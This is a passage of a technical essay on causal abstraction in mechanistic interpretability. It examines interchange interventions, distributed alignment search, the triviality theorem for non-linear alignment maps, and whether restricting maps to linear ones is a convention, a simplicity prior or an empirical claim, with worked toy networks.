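# Linear alignment maps in causal abstraction: methodological convention or empirical claim

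## Alignment maps and why some restriction on them is needed

Causal abstraction is a framework for testing whether a neural network implements a particular algorithm. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies the computations inside trained networks. The researcher guesses the algorithm, changes the network's internal state in the middle of a computation, and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. If the predictions hold across many such changes, the algorithm counts as a correct, if simplified, description of the network. The term also refers to the relation between a simple causal model and a detailed system when the model correctly predicts what the system does under matching interventions.

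The test requires the researcher to connect the algorithm's quantities, such as whether the first two items are equal, to the long lists of numbers in the network. An alignment map makes this connection. It is a function that re-describes the network's numbers so that some of them stand for the algorithm's quantities. Researchers almost always require the map to be linear, although the definition of causal abstraction does not. This requirement could be a convention, a preference for simple maps, or an empirical claim about how networks store information, which could turn out to be false.

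An analysis needs to restrict which alignment maps it allows. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if every invertible map is allowed, then under fairly mild assumptions any network matches any algorithm for its task, so the test can't distinguish between algorithms.

### Networks and algorithms as causal models

Each layer of a network takes in a list of numbers, combines them using weights learned in training, usually applies a simple non-linear function, and passes a new list to the next layer. The numbers a layer produces for one input are its activations, and each position in the list is a neuron. A layer of 16 neurons therefore turns every input into a point in a 16-dimensional space, which is the layer's state on that input.

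Comparing a network with an algorithm requires a common format for both, and *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) uses causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a range of possible values and a mechanism, which is a function that determines the variable's value from the values of other variables. In a network, the neurons are the variables and the weights determine the mechanisms. In an algorithm, the variables are the quantities it computes along the way.

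Their worked example is hierarchical equality, a common task in this literature. The input is two pairs of objects. The right answer is "true" if the objects are equal in both pairs or in neither, and "false" otherwise, so (triangle, triangle, square, square) is true and (triangle, triangle, square, pentagon) is false. The obvious algorithm computes whether the first pair is equal (Y1) and whether the second pair is equal (Y2), then outputs whether Y1 and Y2 match. Y1 and Y2 are high-level variables, the intermediate quantities of the hypothesised algorithm.

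Correct answers don't show whether a network uses this algorithm, since other algorithms give the same answers. Researchers can distinguish them with interventions, which replace a variable's mechanism with a fixed value and let everything downstream recompute. When the algorithm runs on four triangles, Y1, Y2 and the answer are all true. If Y1 is then set to false, the answer becomes false even though the input hasn't changed.

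Doing this to a network is harder because nobody knows in advance which activations represent "false". An interchange intervention avoids this problem by taking the value from another run. The researcher picks two inputs, a base and a source, runs the network on the source, and records the activations thought to stand for Y1. The researcher then runs the network on the base, replaces the activations at the same location with the recorded ones, and lets the computation finish. The same swap in the algorithm gives a prediction. With four triangles as the base and (triangle, square, triangle, triangle) as the source, the swap makes Y1 false, and the algorithm answers "false". If the chosen activations play the same causal role as Y1, the network should also answer "false".

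### When no single neuron holds a variable

In the simplest case, each high-level variable has its own neurons. Geiger and colleagues built such a network by hand for hierarchical equality, with four neurons in one layer for Y1 and the other four for Y2. In trained networks, the variables are rarely separated this way.

Take a layer with two neurons that encodes two binary variables a and b as

h = ((a + b)/√2, (a − b)/√2)

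in a network whose task is to report whether a and b differ. The rest of the network reads the size of the second neuron and ignores its sign. That size is 0 when a and b match and about 0.707 when they differ. The hypothesis to test is an algorithm that holds a and b separately and then compares them.

Suppose that the first neuron stands for a. Let the base be a = b = 1, which gives h = (1.414, 0), and let the source be a = b = 0, which gives h = (0, 0). Swapping the first neuron turns the base state into (0, 0), the state for a = b = 0, so the swap changes both variables when it should change only a. The network then outputs a match, while the algorithm, with a = 0 and b = 1, outputs a difference. Over all sixteen combinations of base and source, swapping the first neuron produces the predicted output in eight, which is no better than chance. The second neuron does equally badly, so the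 network does not seem to contain a when its neurons are tested one at a time.

If we now turn the axes by 45 degrees, the new coordinates are (h1 + h2)/√2 and (h2 − h1)/√2, which equal a and −b. The base becomes (1, −1) and the source stays at (0, 0). Swapping in the source's first coordinate gives (0, −1), and turning the axes back gives h = (0.707, −0.707), which is the network's state for a = 0, b = 1. Only a has changed, and the output now indicates that a and b differ. The outputs for all sixteen combinations of base and source match the algorithm's.

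Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) made the same point in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* with a network that computes "and" and whose first layer rotates its two binary inputs by 20 degrees. The network answers every input correctly. But when the input is (false, true) and the first neuron's value is replaced with its value from (true, true), the network's score is about −0.26. The algorithm predicts "true", which would require a positive score. Undoing the rotation before the swap makes the result match the prediction. A researcher who tested only individual neurons would have rejected a correct hypothesis because of the choice of axes.

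The general procedure uses an alignment map φ, an invertible function on the layer's activations. First, we apply φ to the base state and the source state. Next, we copy the coordinates that stand for the variable from the source to the base. Finally, we apply φ⁻¹ to turn the result back into activations that the network can continue computing with. Because φ is invertible, applying it loses no information about the state.

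The admissible class of an analysis is the set of maps it allows. If φ must leave the neurons as they are, each variable must occupy its own set of neurons. If φ may be any rotation (an orthogonal matrix, which preserves lengths and angles), each variable may occupy any linear subspace, such as a line or a plane. The linear restriction is the rule that only linear maps are admissible. Geiger and colleagues defined the swap for any invertible function and then restricted it to rotations, remarking that non-linear maps would also be well defined but harder to implement efficiently.

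### Scoring a map and searching for one

The standard score for an alignment map is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of interchange interventions after which the network gives the output the algorithm predicts. In the two-neuron example, IIA is 50% for either neuron alone and 100% for the rotation. When the base and source inputs are always the same, the swap changes nothing and IIA equals ordinary task accuracy.

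Intermediate IIA values are hard to interpret. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to evaluate a formula of the form "(o1 and o2) or o3" and found a place in the network that seemed to hold the final answer, with an IIA of about 0.78. The swaps worked mostly on inputs where "o1 and o2" is false. On those inputs the answer equals o3, so a coordinate that tracks only o3 can be mistaken for one that tracks the whole formula.

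In a layer with hundreds of neurons nobody can guess the right rotation. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in the 2023 paper, learns it by gradient descent, the procedure that also trains networks: change the parameters a little at a time in the direction that lowers an error measure. The researcher chooses the layer and the number of coordinates for each variable. The network and the algorithm stay frozen, and only the map changes. For a base b and a source s, let y*(b, s) be the algorithm's output after the swap, and let p(y | b, s, φ) be the probability that the network gives to output y after the matching swap through φ. DAS looks for the map that minimises

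L(φ) = − Σ log p(y*(b, s) | b, s, φ),

where the sum runs over the base–source pairs in a training set. With more than one variable, a single run may take a different source for each. The loss is high when the network, after the swap, gives little probability to the output that the algorithm predicts.

In a small network trained on hierarchical equality, Geiger and colleagues found a rotation of the first layer that reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) for the algorithm with Y1 and Y2. The best groups of neurons found by brute-force search reached 60%. In the third layer, even rotations stayed close to 50%.

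The loss depends only on the network's output after the swap. It does not increase if the swapped state is one that no input would produce, or if the coordinate labelled "Y1" has no other connection with the equality of the first pair. How much harm this does depends on the admissible class of maps.

### The triviality theorem

Sutter and colleagues considered all invertible maps, the largest possible class. They proved that for any network and any algorithm that satisfy five assumptions, there is an alignment map under which the two agree on every interchange intervention. Stated informally, the assumptions are:

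1. The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could list them one after another. Texts and digital images qualify.
2. Every layer keeps the inputs apart, so that no two inputs lead to the same activations.
3. Every output is reachable from every layer. For each output, some setting of the activations makes the rest of the network produce it, without a tie.
4. The algorithm fits in the network. There are enough layers and neurons to give each variable a neuron of its own, in the right order, with at least one neuron per layer left over.
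5. The network solves the task.

None of the five concerns how the network arrives at its answers. The theorem is related to older arguments about whether any physical object could count as running any program, but its proof is by construction, and a small case shows all the main steps.

We can also test the network that reports whether a and b differ against another algorithm. This algorithm computes a binary variable c, which is 1 if a and b are both 1, and answers "differ" if at least one of a and b is 1 and c is 0. Its answers are correct on all four inputs. But the network does not appear to need c, since it only subtracts b from a and bases its answer on the size of the result.

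If the inputs are numbered 1 to 4, an alignment map can send each input's state to a latent pair (value of c, number of the input). An interchange intervention on c takes the value of c from the source and the input number from the base. If the base and source have the same value of c, the result is the base's own pair, so the network continues as usual and answers correctly, because it solves the task. If the values differ, the result is a crossed pair, such as (1, 1), which is input number 1 with c set to 1. No input produces a crossed pair, so the map's inverse can send it to any state not already assigned to another pair. That choice affects IIA only through the answer the rest of the network gives from that state.

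| Input (a, b) | Latent pair | Crossed pair | Algorithm's answer for the crossed pair | A state that will do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: (0, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | match | (5, 0) |
| 2: (0, 1) | (0, 2) | (1, 2) | match | (6, 0) |
| 3: (1, 0) | (0, 3) | (1, 3) | match | (7, 0) |
| 4: (1, 1) | (1, 4) | (0, 4) | differ | (5, 3) |

The network's output depends only on the size of the second neuron's activation, so it is "match" at (5, 0), (6, 0) and (7, 0) and "differ" at (5, 3). Of the sixteen combinations of base and source, ten leave the base state unchanged and six lead to a crossed pair. All sixteen give the predicted output, so IIA is 100%. But c is computed in the map, which looks up the required answer and picks a state that yields it.

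No linear map can do the same here. Under a linear map, replacing the c-coordinates of input 1 with those of input 4 moves the state by some fixed amount d, and the reverse swap moves it by −d. The second neuron starts at 0 for both inputs, so the swaps leave it with values of equal size and opposite sign. The network therefore gives the same answer after both swaps, but the algorithm requires "match" after the first and "differ" after the second. A linear map has to treat crossed pairs consistently with the natural ones, whereas an arbitrary invertible map can set the outcome for each crossed pair separately.

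The general proof extends this trick to many variables, many layers and infinitely many inputs, and uses each assumption. Because each layer gives different inputs different states, the map can label every state with the input that produced it. Sutter and colleagues put a complete label into every coordinate, which is possible because there are only countably many states to label and uncountably many real numbers to use as labels. The crossed combinations are also countable, but uncountably many states yield a given output. This is because if one state yields it without a tie, so does every state close enough, and even a tiny ball contains uncountably many points. The map can therefore always find an unused state for a crossed combination. The spare neuron in each layer carries the label forward, so later variables can recover the information they need. The fifth assumption covers runs in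 which no swap happens.

Sutter and colleagues assume that different inputs produce different activations. They proved that this holds with probability one for a transformer, the type of network behind language models, when its weights are random and rounding is ignored. They also ran 1.28 million random inputs through a small trained network, repeated this with ten random seeds, and found no two inputs that produced the same activations. The third assumption can fail, since some language models contain words that no activation can make the top choice, though the paper cites evidence that this is rare. The countability assumption is a technicality on a real computer, where everything is finite. Spare states still far outnumber inputs there, since even sixteen neurons of 32 bits each have 2^512 possible settings.

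### Learned maps on trained and untrained networks

A map can exist even if no search can find it. The map in the proof needs perfect information about the network and every input, which makes it an extreme case of overfitting. So Sutter and colleagues also ran DAS with non-linear maps to see how far the theorem holds in practice. They used reversible residual networks (RevNets), neural networks whose input can be computed exactly from their output. RevNets with more or wider layers allow more complicated maps. Sutter and colleagues compared RevNets with orthogonal matrices and with the untransformed neurons.

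The first task was hierarchical equality, with each object a list of four random numbers. The network had three layers of 16 neurons and answered almost perfectly after training. For each algorithm, the map was trained on 1.28 million interchange interventions, and IIA was measured on 10,000 others. Linear maps reproduced the pattern found in 2023, with a steep fall in IIA by the third layer. With a ten-layer RevNet as the map, the fall disappeared, and IIA for the algorithm with Y1 and Y2 was close to perfect in all three layers. The linear result therefore shows where linear maps can recover the network's equality variables, rather than where the network keeps them.

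They then applied the method to the network before training, when its weights were random. The most complex map reached over 80% IIA in the first layer, taking the best of five runs. The fifth assumption fails here because the network has learned nothing, but the swaps can still succeed if every coordinate is a label that identifies its input. A swap between two different inputs then generally leads to a state that no input produces, and the map can be chosen so that this state gives the right output, even where the network's own answer would have been wrong. The network only needs to have some state for each answer. As training went on, simpler maps gradually reached higher IIA as well.

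A third experiment is the most informative because the right answer was known beforehand. The task was to evaluate "(A and B) or (B and C)", where A, B and C are each an equality between two objects. One algorithm computes the two conjunctions and joins them with "or". Another computes "A or C" and joins it with B using "and". The two give the same output on every input but can differ under interventions. Sutter and colleagues trained a network to implement the first algorithm in its second layer. Linear maps at that layer gave perfect IIA for the first algorithm and about 0.75 for the second. In a network trained to implement the second algorithm, linear maps gave perfect IIA for the second and about 0.65 for the first. With RevNets these differences almost disappeared, so the researchers could no longer use IIA to identify the algorithm they had trained the network to implement.

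For one hierarchical equality algorithm, IIA stayed near 50% with bare neurons, linear maps and RevNets. This "identity of first argument" algorithm copies the first object into its only intermediate variable and leaves the whole comparison to the last step. The theorem covers this algorithm too, and Sutter and colleagues traced the failure to the size of the RevNet. Its IIA on its own training data was over 99% with only 1,000 examples, but no higher than 55% with the usual 1.28 million. The activations still distinguish the inputs, but the differences can be very small. Among inputs that agree on both equalities, the closest pairs were about 0.085 apart at the input and about 0.0006 apart after the first layer. For inputs that differ on at least one equality, the smallest distance after the first layer was around twenty times larger. A map for this algorithm has to separate states that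 the network has placed very close together, and a ten-layer RevNet was too small to do this. RevNets of a given size are therefore also a restricted class, though a much larger one than linear maps.

The second main setting tested indirect object identification in Pythia language models with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. In this task, a sentence introduces two people, say Juana and Kristi, and then has Kristi give something to someone; the model should continue with "Juana". The algorithm under test uses one binary variable to record whether the giver was named first or second, then answers with the other name. Interventions in the middle layer replaced half of the coordinates.

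Only the two larger models learn this task. But with RevNets, IIA was close to perfect for all four sizes when the weights were random. The trained 31M and 70M models, which did not learn the task, could also be matched to the algorithm, though less well than before training. Sutter and colleagues suggest that the activations of these small models become concentrated in a few directions late in training, which makes the information harder for the map to recover. Whatever the cause, a score that is higher for random weights than for trained ones does not measure what the model has learned.

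Sutter and colleagues tracked IIA through the training of the 410M model, which begins to get the task right at around step 3,000. An eight-layer RevNet gave near-perfect IIA at every step they tested, including before training. A four-layer RevNet did nearly as well, apart from a dip at step 1,000, and RevNets of one or two layers reached near-perfect IIA later. Linear maps approached perfect IIA only in the fully trained model, and their IIA rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy on the task. Five other training runs of the model gave mostly similar results. In one of them the model never learned the task. In another the model learned it but the search found no good map, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to poor tuning of the search.

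These results are limited, since the maps for untrained models failed on sentences with names that the search had not seen. Sutter and colleagues write that the contrast between RevNets and linear maps inclines them towards the view that the model encodes the variable linearly, but that they cannot justify this formally. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so part of their success may come from the map doing the task.

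### Which restriction

The theorem rules out allowing all invertible maps, but any rule that blocks its construction would answer it, and linearity is only one such rule. Smoothness is not enough, because in two or more dimensions a smooth invertible map can carry any finite list of distinct points to any other such list of the same length, and so could do everything in the table above. But one could go back to bare neurons, which is stricter than linearity, or allow RevNets up to some fixed size, which is looser. One could also require that every swapped state be one that some input produces. In the two-neuron network, that rule admits the 45-degree rotation for a and b and excludes every perfect map for c, without requiring linearity.

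The position paper *Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability* proposes a quite different kind of restriction. It argues that the search space of alignment maps is essentially unconstrained, and that for language models the constraints should come from linguistic theory. An analysis by causal abstraction needs some restriction on its alignment maps, but the proof by Sutter and colleagues gives no reason to prefer linear maps to any of these alternatives.

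## Three readings of the restriction to linear maps

A researcher who allows only linear maps can defend the restriction in three ways. It may be part of what the researcher means by "implements", in which case it can be inconvenient but not false. It may express a preference for simple maps, which strong enough evidence could overturn. Or it may rest on a belief, which could be wrong, that networks store their variables in linear subspaces. The same experiment therefore supports different conclusions, depending on which defence the researcher is using.

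Papers often leave open which of the three readings applies. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) sorted papers by what they use the hypothesis for. A substantial fraction invoke it mainly to justify linear tools.

### The restriction as a convention

A convention is a rule people adopt by stipulation, like measuring distances in kilometres. The linear restriction is a convention if it helps define "implements".

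*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives a definition that leaves room for such a rule. A system implements an algorithm, relative to a class C of admissible alignment maps, if under at least one map in C interventions on the system have the effects that the algorithm predicts. Without C, "implements" is incomplete, much as "is moving" is incomplete without a frame of reference.

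Their example uses two circuits that both solve hierarchical equality on binary inputs. One computes Y1 and Y2 and then compares them. The other computes the final answer from all four inputs in a single step, and also records Y1 in a variable that has no effect on the answer. No variable in this second circuit holds Y2, but Y2 is true exactly when Y1 equals the final answer, so an invertible map can calculate it from the circuit's two variables. The one-step circuit therefore implements the algorithm with Y1 and Y2 if C contains that map, but not if C allows no re-description.

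Many people would say that the one-step circuit does not really implement the algorithm, whatever C contains. Geiger, Harding and Icard think this intuition is about what makes a good explanation. They are inclined to accept the definition with any class of maps, and therefore the triviality theorem's consequence that nearly every network implements every algorithm for its task. Even with a contrived map, a researcher can control the network's output by setting the algorithm's variables. But the map may be useless on untried inputs, which people usually want an explanation to cover. They suggest that prediction on new inputs is part of the reason to favour linear maps. They expect the right restriction to differ between brains and artificial networks, and between tasks.

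The classic model for this kind of convention is Henri Poincaré's account of geometry. In *Science and Hypothesis*, the French mathematician concluded that the principles of geometry are conventions, though not arbitrary ones. He imagined a world inside a sphere, where the temperature falls from the centre to absolute zero at the surface and all bodies shrink in the same proportion as they cool. The inhabitants' measuring rods shrink too, so their measurements fit a non-Euclidean geometry. An outsider can explain the same measurements with Euclidean geometry and shrinking rods. In a passage that Today in Science History reprints, Poincaré wrote that asking whether Euclidean geometry is true makes no more sense than asking whether Cartesian coordinates are true and polar coordinates false.

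The philosopher Hans Reichenbach separated the conventional part of geometry from the factual part. To measure the shape of space, we must first stipulate what counts as a constant length, for example the length of a rigid rod carried from place to place. Reichenbach called such a stipulation a coordinative definition. Once it is fixed, the geometry can be tested by observation. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hans Reichenbach*, he rejected Poincaré's view that convention selects the geometry, and held that observation favours a non-Euclidean one.

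Read as a convention, the restriction to linear maps works like a coordinative definition. Researchers stipulate that the maps must be linear, but whether a given network implements a given algorithm through a linear map is then a matter of fact. Sutter and colleagues call this relation "linear abstraction", which makes the stipulation explicit in every claim that uses the term.

Poincaré's remark about coordinates applies only partly to alignment maps. Every invertible map describes a state completely, so no map describes a single state more truly than another. But an interchange intervention copies some coordinates from one run into another and leaves the rest unchanged, so the choice of coordinates affects the network's resulting state. Two researchers who allow different classes of maps can get different scores from the same network, but their conclusions contradict each other only if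 they don't specify which class they allowed.

### The restriction as a simplicity prior

A researcher with a simplicity prior prefers simpler hypotheses or maps before seeing the data, but the data can outweigh that preference. The prior can be a rule of method or a claim about probability.

A rule of method might be to try linear maps first and move on to more complicated ones only if they fail. An electrician may likewise check the fuse first because it takes only a minute, even if most faults lie elsewhere. Another such rule guards against maps that perform the computation attributed to the network. Lee and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Hewitt and Manning, who showed that a linear function of a language model's activations can recover distances in a sentence's grammatical tree. Hewitt and Manning kept the function linear so that it could not learn to parse sentences by itself. They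 didn't need to assume that networks usually represent grammar linearly.

The claim about probability is that networks are more likely to use simple encodings than complicated ones. It enters the assessment of evidence through Bayes' rule:

P(linear | data) / P(non-linear | data) = [P(data | linear) / P(data | non-linear)] × [P(linear) / P(non-linear)]

If the data are equally probable under both hypotheses, the prior odds determine which is more probable. Suppose a researcher starts with odds of 9 to 1 in favour of a linear encoding, then obtains data that are 90 times more probable under a non-linear one. The odds are now 10 to 1 against linearity. The researcher was not wrong to start from 9 to 1, and a single non-linear variable doesn't refute the general claim that linear encodings are more common.

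Reichenbach argued that convention alone cannot justify the scientific preference for simpler hypotheses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hans Reichenbach* describes a 1930 essay in which he considered the view that induction is merely a principle for putting science in order. He objected that an arbitrary convention could pick any hypothesis that fits the phenomena, not just the simplest. The entry adds that his essay did not explain the preference either.

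Researchers usually search only among linear maps, which is stricter than applying a simplicity prior. It amounts to giving non-linear encodings a prior probability of zero, which no data can raise under Bayes' rule. A researcher who defends the restriction as a prior must therefore be willing to try non-linear maps at some point, and should be able to say what result would lead them to do so.

A simplicity prior also ranks maps within the linear class and outside it. Leaving the neurons as they are is simpler than rotating them, and a rotation is simpler than a general invertible matrix, which can also stretch and skew. Among non-linear maps, one that a short formula describes is simpler than a table with a separate entry for each input, but the linear restriction excludes both.

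### The restriction as an empirical commitment

The third defence relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that networks encode features in directions or linear subspaces of their activations. A feature here is any property of the input that researchers try to find or change in a network. Lee and colleagues counted two new papers that used the hypothesis's name in 2022, 149 in 2024 and 447 in 2025.

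Sutter and colleagues link each class of maps in their experiments to a hypothesis about how information is encoded. The identity map, which leaves the neurons as they are, corresponds to the hypothesis that particular neurons carry the information. Linear maps correspond to the linear representation hypothesis, and RevNets to the hypothesis that information may be encoded non-linearly. They advise using only linear maps if there is reason to believe the linear hypothesis for the features in question.

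In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues treat the linear representation hypothesis as separate from their theory. They argue that a theoretical framework should allow any decomposition of a network into separate features, and that experiments can show whether a particular decomposition is useful. If the hypothesis is correct, rotations should be enough.

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) points out that researchers still disagree on how to formulate the linear representation hypothesis. One version says that each feature corresponds to a one-dimensional direction. Certain models arrange the months of the year in a circle, which some researchers consider a problem for this version. Distributed alignment search (DAS) assumes less, because it can give a variable several coordinates. A circle lies in a plane, which is a linear subspace that a rotation can isolate.

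Versions also differ in how many features they cover. Following Lewis Smith, Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong form, in which networks represent all the features they use as linear directions, from a weak form, in which they represent only some features this way. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) words the strong form as "all or the vast majority". A single non-linear feature refutes a claim about all features, but a claim about the vast majority allows many exceptions, and testing it requires some way of counting features.

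The strong form would justify the linear restriction for every variable and every layer. Lee and colleagues consider this form easy to test and list several counterexamples, including the circular encoding of the days of the week.

No counterexample can refute the weak form, because it claims only that some features are linear. One linear feature in one network is enough to confirm it. The two-neuron network from the previous section, which holds a and b along two diagonal lines, already does so if hand-built networks count. The weak form therefore can't support the linear restriction, since a researcher can't infer from it that a particular variable is linear in a particular layer.

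Evidence does not transfer easily between such cases. Lee and colleagues point out that two studies of "gender" may be about different things: one was about whether a single direction leads from "king" to "queen", and the other was about gender bias in whole sentences about nurses. They also remark that a physicist gathering evidence for a hypothesis can count on the universe staying the same, but new language models keep replacing the ones that researchers have studied.

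They therefore propose a local form, in which a claim of linearity must specify four things: a model M, a location l in the model, a feature f, and a distribution D of inputs. Their examples illustrate how much f and D can matter. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg trained linear probes, which are classifiers that predict a feature from a network's activations, on a model trained on records of Othello games. The probes reached only 62–75% accuracy at predicting whether a piece was black or white, but 99% in the fourth of seven layers at predicting whether it belonged to the player or the opponent. The choice of data made a similar difference for GloVe, an older set of word vectors. Simple vector arithmetic on GloVe reportedly solved 75% of the word analogies in one test but fewer than 30% in a larger one.

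### When a network forms a representation and when it uses one

The local form also separates two claims that researchers often conflate. The first is that the network represents the feature linearly, so that a linear function can read it from the activations. The second is that the network uses this representation to produce its output.

For formation, let emb(x) be the activations at location l for input x, and let y(x) be the true value of the feature. The researcher chooses a measure of error ℓ and a tolerance ε. The model linearly represents the feature at l over D if there are a matrix W and a vector b such that

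E[ ℓ( W·emb(x) + b, y(x) ) ] ≤ ε,

where E is the average over inputs from D. If ℓ counts wrong classifications, this means that some linear probe has an error rate of at most ε.

For use, the researcher specifies an intervention on the activations at l. The model uses the representation if the intervention changes the output in the way that a change in the feature should. In DAS, with a rotation R, a base state h_b and a source state h_s, the intervention is

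h_b → Rᵀ[ (I − Π) R h_b + Π R h_s ].

This is the matrix form of the interchange intervention from the previous section. The matrix Π keeps the coordinates that stand for the variable and sets the others to zero, I − Π does the reverse, and Rᵀ undoes the rotation.

A network can form a representation of a feature without using it. Suppose we add a neuron that perfectly records some feature of the input but has no outgoing connections. A linear probe can read the feature from this neuron without error, but changing the neuron's value has no effect on the output.

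Use doesn't imply linear formation either, because a network can depend on a variable that no linear function can recover at that layer. Lee and colleagues' definition doesn't cover this case, since its condition for use applies only to features that meet the condition for formation. The next example is a network of this kind.

### A network that uses a radius

Suppose a layer has two neurons, h = (h1, h2), and each input puts it in one of eight states. Each state is a point at distance r = 1 or r = 2 from the origin, directly to the right, left, above or below. For example, the states on the right are (1, 0) and (2, 0), and those below are (0, −1) and (0, −2).

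The next layer has four neurons, one for each direction:

ReLU(h1), ReLU(−h1), ReLU(h2), ReLU(−h2),

where ReLU(x) is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. Their sum is |h1| + |h2|, which equals r in all eight states. The network outputs "large" if the sum is over 1.5 and "small" if it is not, together with the direction whose neuron has the highest value. In the state (0, −2), the four values are 0, 0, 0 and 2, and the output is "large, down".

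The algorithm being tested stores the radius and the direction as separate variables and outputs both. When a researcher swaps in the source's radius, the output should combine it with the base's direction. The test is informative only if the output includes the direction. If the network output only the radius, copying the source's entire state would always give the right answer.

The network is built to compute r and use it, but no straight line in the plane of h1 and h2 separates the small-radius points from the large-radius points. The origin is halfway between (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so a line with all the small points on one side has the origin on that side too. The same holds for the large points, and the origin can't be on both sides. The best linear probe gets six of the eight points right, for instance by calling a point large when h1 + h2 is over 1.5. By the definition above, the layer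 linearly represents r only if the researcher tolerates an error rate of 25%. If the data contained only points to the right of the origin or above it, the same probe would make no errors.

Now let the base be (2, 0) and the source (0, 1). Taking the radius from the source and keeping the direction of the base should give (1, 0). No rotation with one swapped coordinate gives this state. For every angle of rotation, the swapped state lies on the circle whose diameter runs from the base to the source, and this circle meets the horizontal axis only at (2, 0) and (0, 0). Some other states on the circle give the output "small, right", but no input produces them.

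A linear map that skews the axes can reach (1, 0). Its new coordinates are h1 + h2 and h2, and the swap copies h1 + h2 from the source and keeps h2 from the base. This works for the source (0, 1) because h1 + h2 equals the radius for points directly to the right of the origin or directly above it. It fails for other sources, as the table shows for the base (2, 0). A swap in polar coordinates (radius and angle) gives the right result every time.

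| Source | Algorithm's prediction | State after copying the radius | State after copying h1 + h2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | small, right | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| (0, −1) | small, right | (1, 0) | (−1, 0), output "small, left" |
| (1, 0) | small, right | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| (−2, 0) | large, right | (2, 0) | (−2, 0), output "large, left" |

No linear map gets every case right, however many coordinates it copies. Under a linear map, the swap moves the base by an amount proportional to the difference between source and base. From (2, 0), the difference to (−2, 0) is four times the difference to (1, 0), so the swap moves the base four times as far. With (1, 0) as the source, the output should become "small", which requires h1 to fall by more than 0.5. With (−2, 0) as the source, h1 then falls by more than 2 and becomes negative, and the output can no longer be "right". Interchange intervention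 accuracy (IIA) is therefore below 100% for every linear map at this layer, while the polar map reaches 100% on all 64 combinations of base and source. (The polar map is invertible everywhere except at the origin, which no input reaches.)

One layer later, a linear map is enough. The four neurons sum to r, so a linear probe can recover r exactly. For the swap, we subtract the base's sum from the source's sum and add a quarter of the difference to each neuron. This is a rotation map with one swapped coordinate. The sum now matches the source's, while the neuron with the highest value is the same as in the base. With (2, 0) as the base and (0, 1) as the source, the four values change from (2, 0, 0, 0) to (1.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25), and the output is "small, right". IIA is 100%, but the swap relies on states that no input produces, because a ReLU neuron never outputs a negative value.

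On the conventional reading, whether the network implements the algorithm at the two-neuron layer depends on the stipulated class of maps. It does if the class includes polar coordinates, but not if the class is restricted to linear maps. Neither result counts against the stipulation. But anyone who adopts the linear convention has to accept that a network can fail to implement the algorithm at a layer even when it goes on to compute and use that layer's radius, which is a reason to doubt that the convention is useful here.

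A researcher with a simplicity prior would start with linear maps, find that none reaches 100%, and have good reason to move on to the polar map. A table that lists a suitable state for every combination would also reach 100%, but the polar map is simpler and also works on inputs outside the test, for which the table has no entries. At any angle, |h1| + |h2| is at most 1.42 for a radius of 1 and at least 2 for a radius of 2, so the network still classifies the size correctly on these inputs, including after a swap in polar coordinates.

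On the empirical reading, the network is a counterexample to the strong form if that form is meant to cover hand-built networks, and it has no bearing on the weak form. With a tolerance below 25%, the local form, which claims that the network represents r linearly at a given layer, is false at the two-neuron layer and true at the next. The example shows that a network can use a variable it does not encode linearly, but it does not show whether, or how often, trained networks do so.

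### What a researcher may conclude from a linear search

Suppose a linear search succeeds, with an IIA close to 100% on new combinations of base and source. If the restriction to linear maps is a convention, the researcher can conclude that the network linearly implements the algorithm at this layer, on inputs like those tested. This conclusion requires no assumption about how networks store information. It leaves open whether the network relies on the aligned subspace when nobody intervenes.

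If the restriction is read as a simplicity prior, a researcher who finds a linear map that works doesn't need to try more complicated ones. If a RevNet scores equally well, the data don't favour the linear map over the RevNet, so a researcher who reports a linear encoding is relying on the prior. If the prior is only a methodological rule, it supports reporting the linear map as the simplest one that works, but it does not make a linear encoding more probable.

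On the empirical reading, success supports a claim about only one model, location, feature and distribution. That claim concerns use rather than formation, because DAS scores only the output after the swap. A researcher who also wants to claim formation can train a linear probe. Even the claim about use needs care, because Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) found in *Parasite Features* that linear maps can score well by joining directions that are unrelated in the model's own computation. They conclude that matching the algorithm under intervention is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful description of the model, even with rotations.

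Suppose the search for a linear map fails. If the restriction is a convention and the search was thorough, the researcher can conclude that the network does not linearly implement the algorithm at this layer, but nothing about other classes of maps. If the restriction is a simplicity prior, the failure is a reason to try the next simplest class. The failure also lowers the probability that the network uses the variable at all, by an amount that depends on how probable a non-linear encoding was beforehand.

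On the empirical reading, a failed search shows that at least one of four assumptions is false, but not which one: that the network uses the variable at this layer, that it encodes the variable linearly, that the researcher allowed enough coordinates, and that gradient descent found the best map. Someone who has independent evidence that the encoding is linear, and who trusts the search, may conclude that the network does not use the variable there. In the radius network, we know the variable is in use, so the same failure shows that the encoding is non-linear. Linear probes have the same limitation. Lee and colleagues describe work by White and colleagues, who recovered the grammatical structure of sentences in several languages more accurately with a non-linear probe than with comparable linear ones.

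It is a mistake to justify the choice of maps under one reading and draw the conclusion under another. A researcher might defend the linear restriction as a convention, which requires no evidence, and then infer from a failed search that the network does not use the variable. That inference requires the linear representation hypothesis to hold for this variable at this layer. In the case of the radius network's two-neuron layer, a researcher would wrongly conclude that the network does not use the radius stored there.

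## Linearity as a simplicity prior

If the linear restriction expresses a preference for simple maps, researchers might not need evidence about how networks store information. The argument has four premises:

1. Flexible enough maps can match any algorithm to any network, so a good fit by itself shows nothing.
2. Among the maps that fit, researchers should prefer simpler ones.
3. Linear maps are the simplest useful class.
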